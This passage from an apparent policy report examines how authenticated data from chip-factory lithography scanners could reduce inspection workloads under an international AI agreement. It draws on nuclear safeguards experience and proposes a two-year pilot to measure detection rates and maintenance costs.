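Scanners are also concentrated at a few sites, so two inspectors could check 20 machines on one trip. Gao and Desta describe inspectors in Canada similarly sealing several fuel containers per visit. The machines could share a data link and a technician's visit too, which would keep *M* down.

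### Obstacles to using scanner data

Adding authentication to existing equipment can take many years. The first draft of the EDAS agreement dates from June 2006, and the field trial ran from March to November 2015. In December 2016 Sandia was still looking for a company to sell the device and planning a tamper-indicating case for it. EDAS also can't verify that the sensor feeding it is accurate. *Enhanced Data Authentication System* states that safeguards normally depend on measurements fully independent of the operator. Thomas intended the copied data to complement independent instruments, not replace them. An inspectorate that used only copied scanner data would have good reason to set *t* low.

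Factory operators might also refuse to share data, though some might prefer data links to visitors. For data centres, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that sensitive sites could use more automated verification and give foreign inspectors less access. A chip factory's operators might want the same arrangement if they worried more about inspectors seeing the production line than about exposure counts leaving the site.

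The manufacturer, ASML, may be unable to help a verifier by installing sensors or explaining the logs. Fedasiuk and Torres propose restricting the servicing of existing DUV machines in China, which could prevent ASML's engineers from working on those scanners.

The forecasts of 5% and 20% depended on the IAEA's broader conclusion, which let the agency check spent fuel less often. The closest equivalent for scanners would be a finding that a state has no hidden data centres where it could use undeclared chips. No verifier can make that finding yet. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the computing power needed for a violation falls, hidden facilities will be the first thing verifiers can no longer detect. They estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 Nvidia H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones.

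At 60 chips per wafer and 20 EUV passes per wafer, 10,000 chips need about 170 wafers and 3,300 passes. A fast EUV scanner can make that many passes in less than 15 hours. A verifier that might miss a data centre with 10,000 chips therefore has little reason to check declared scanners less often.

### Counting the saving only once

An agreement on scanners could include data transmission from the start. Belgium's nuclear regulator, FANC (2022), reports that treating safeguards only as add-ons to existing facilities did not ensure the best results in Belgium or Finland. Kanasewich similarly expects safeguards to cost less in new reactors than in Canada's existing ones.

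The baseline would then already include the saving. Suppose planners estimate that a regime would need 1,000 person-days a year without scanner data and 750 with it. If the agreement adopts the regime with data, its inspectorate should budget for 750 days. Applying the 25% saving again would cut the budget to about 560 days and leave the inspectorate understaffed.

The percentage saved is measured against a regime that needs 1,000 days, which nobody would ever observe, so planners could make the data look more valuable by assuming a less efficient regime for comparison. The total number of days each design needs is therefore more useful to negotiators than the percentage saved.

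### Scanner tasks that would stay on site

Inspectors would first have to confirm that each declared scanner exists and is at its declared location. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that inspectors could also use the number of lithography machines to estimate a factory's maximum chip output. After the first visit, inspectors could do some of these checks by live video. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote inspections of AI chips as cheaper but less robust than visits, and suggests using them to follow up on-site inspections. A scanner is much harder to swap than a chip, but a video call alone is weak evidence of which building the machine is in.

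Someone also has to install the sealed sensors and later check the seals, the wiring and the machine's other openings. Frequent repairs could use up many of the inspection days that a scanner's data save, because each repair may break a seal that an inspector has to replace.

Inspectors would need to watch when a factory moved or dismantled a scanner, since the factory could otherwise report the machine as scrapped and send it elsewhere. For chips, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests that inspectors could watch the destruction, or that owners could store the chips until they were obsolete. Storage would work less well for scanners because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, whereas manufacturing equipment can keep producing chips for many more.

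Gaps in the data would require some visits. Boyer and colleagues found that inspectors could still verify a small enrichment plant's output with up to a month of data missing each year, but a large plant's with no more than a week missing. Scanner monitoring may tolerate a single gap better. An advanced wafer usually spends many weeks in the factory and returns to the scanners dozens of times, so an undeclared wafer would probably appear in the records before or after a one-week gap. Frequent short gaps would be more suspicious, because a factory could time its undeclared exposures to fall within them. The verifier should therefore limit the total length of gaps in a year as well as the length of each one.

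Scanner data would save no time in the search for undeclared machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes checking building designs for secret rooms and monitoring what passes through the gates, as well as inspecting declared factories. Inspectors could visit suspicious sites elsewhere at short notice. Records of ASML's sales would help direct the search, but they would not cover a new manufacturer. The trade publication Verdict says Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to hide. If that changes, searches will take more of inspectors' time and *v* will fall.

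### Days saved and trips saved

The middle case could save many trips or none. If the 1,000 person-days consist of ten visits a year to each of ten factories, by two inspectors for five days each, the inspectors make 200 individual journeys a year. The data replace 300 of those person-days, and technicians add 50.

| Arrangement | Person-days on site | Individual journeys |
|---|---|---|
| No scanner data | 1,000 | 200 |
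| Same visits, averaging 3.5 days; technicians come for one day at a time | 750 | 250 |
| Three visits in ten dropped; technicians come for one day at a time | 750 | 190 |
| Three visits in ten dropped; technicians stay for five days | 750 | 150 |

All three arrangements with data save 250 person-days, but the first adds 50 trips and the last saves 50. Inspectors can drop a visit only if every task planned for it can be replaced or can wait. If they still have to check a seal every month, for example, the data will shorten their visits but save no trips. Connecting only 19 of a factory's 20 scanners may also save no trips.

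### A pilot to measure the saving

A pilot could replace the assumed values of *v*, *t* and *M* with measurements. It might cover 60 EUV and DUV scanners at three factories for two years.

The first step would be to show that the monitoring equipment does not disturb production. *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes suitable tests. Engineers at Sandia sent the same data with the EDAS box connected, disconnected and switched off, and confirmed that the operator's signal did not change. They also tried to send data from the box into the operator's system, and compared the inspectors' copy with the original byte by byte. The scanner manufacturer could repeat these tests on a machine in its own factory before anyone connected the equipment to a customer's machine.

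EDAS also lets the operator bypass the box at any time and for any reason. Chip factories would probably insist on the same right. The pilot should count each bypass as a gap in the data. Inspectors would notice a bypass because the box detects disconnected cables and sends a regular signal to show that it is working.

To measure *v*, inspectors would work without scanner data for the first six months and record their time by task. They should record both hours and whole days, since a shorter visit may still count as a full day.

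Measuring *t* would take two teams over the next six months. One would see only the data and record its conclusions, and the other would inspect in person without seeing the data. The factories would stage violations on dates that neither team knew. They might expose undeclared wafers, disconnect a sensor or replay an old log. The second team's findings would also help explain ambiguous records. Thomas and colleagues expected this problem in their field trial at a British nuclear fuel plant, where a weight reading might come from a new uranium cylinder or a second weighing of the same one. A repeated exposure on a scanner could likewise come from an undeclared wafer or a second attempt at a faulty layer.

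The verifier should decide in advance how many staged violations the data team must detect before data can replace a task. If the team detects 30 out of 30, the verifier can be 95% confident that it would detect at least about 90% of similar violations. For the same confidence that it would detect at least 95%, the team would have to detect 60 out of 60. Suppose that data could in principle replace 400 hours of work, and the team passes the test for tasks that take up 300 of those hours. The pilot's estimate of *t* would then be 0.75. The true value is probably no higher, because a government trying to cheat would be more inventive than the people staging the tests.

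In the second year, inspectors would stop doing the tasks that passed, apart from a few random checks. The organisers would measure *M* by recording every extra day on site for repairs, new seals and investigations of gaps. They would keep separate counts of journeys, hours spent reviewing data and time lost by the factory. A small pilot would give a poor estimate of *M* because the number of failures could vary widely by chance. If each sensor failed once every two years on average, ten sensors would have about five failures in a year, but could have one or ten. Sixty sensors would have about 30, with a likely range of 20 to 40.

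The result would depend partly on who is on the data team. Inspectors from a country that trusts ASML and its software might accept records that a rival country's inspectors would reject. Each side in a future agreement should therefore have its own data team and calculate its own *t*, and planners should use the lower value.
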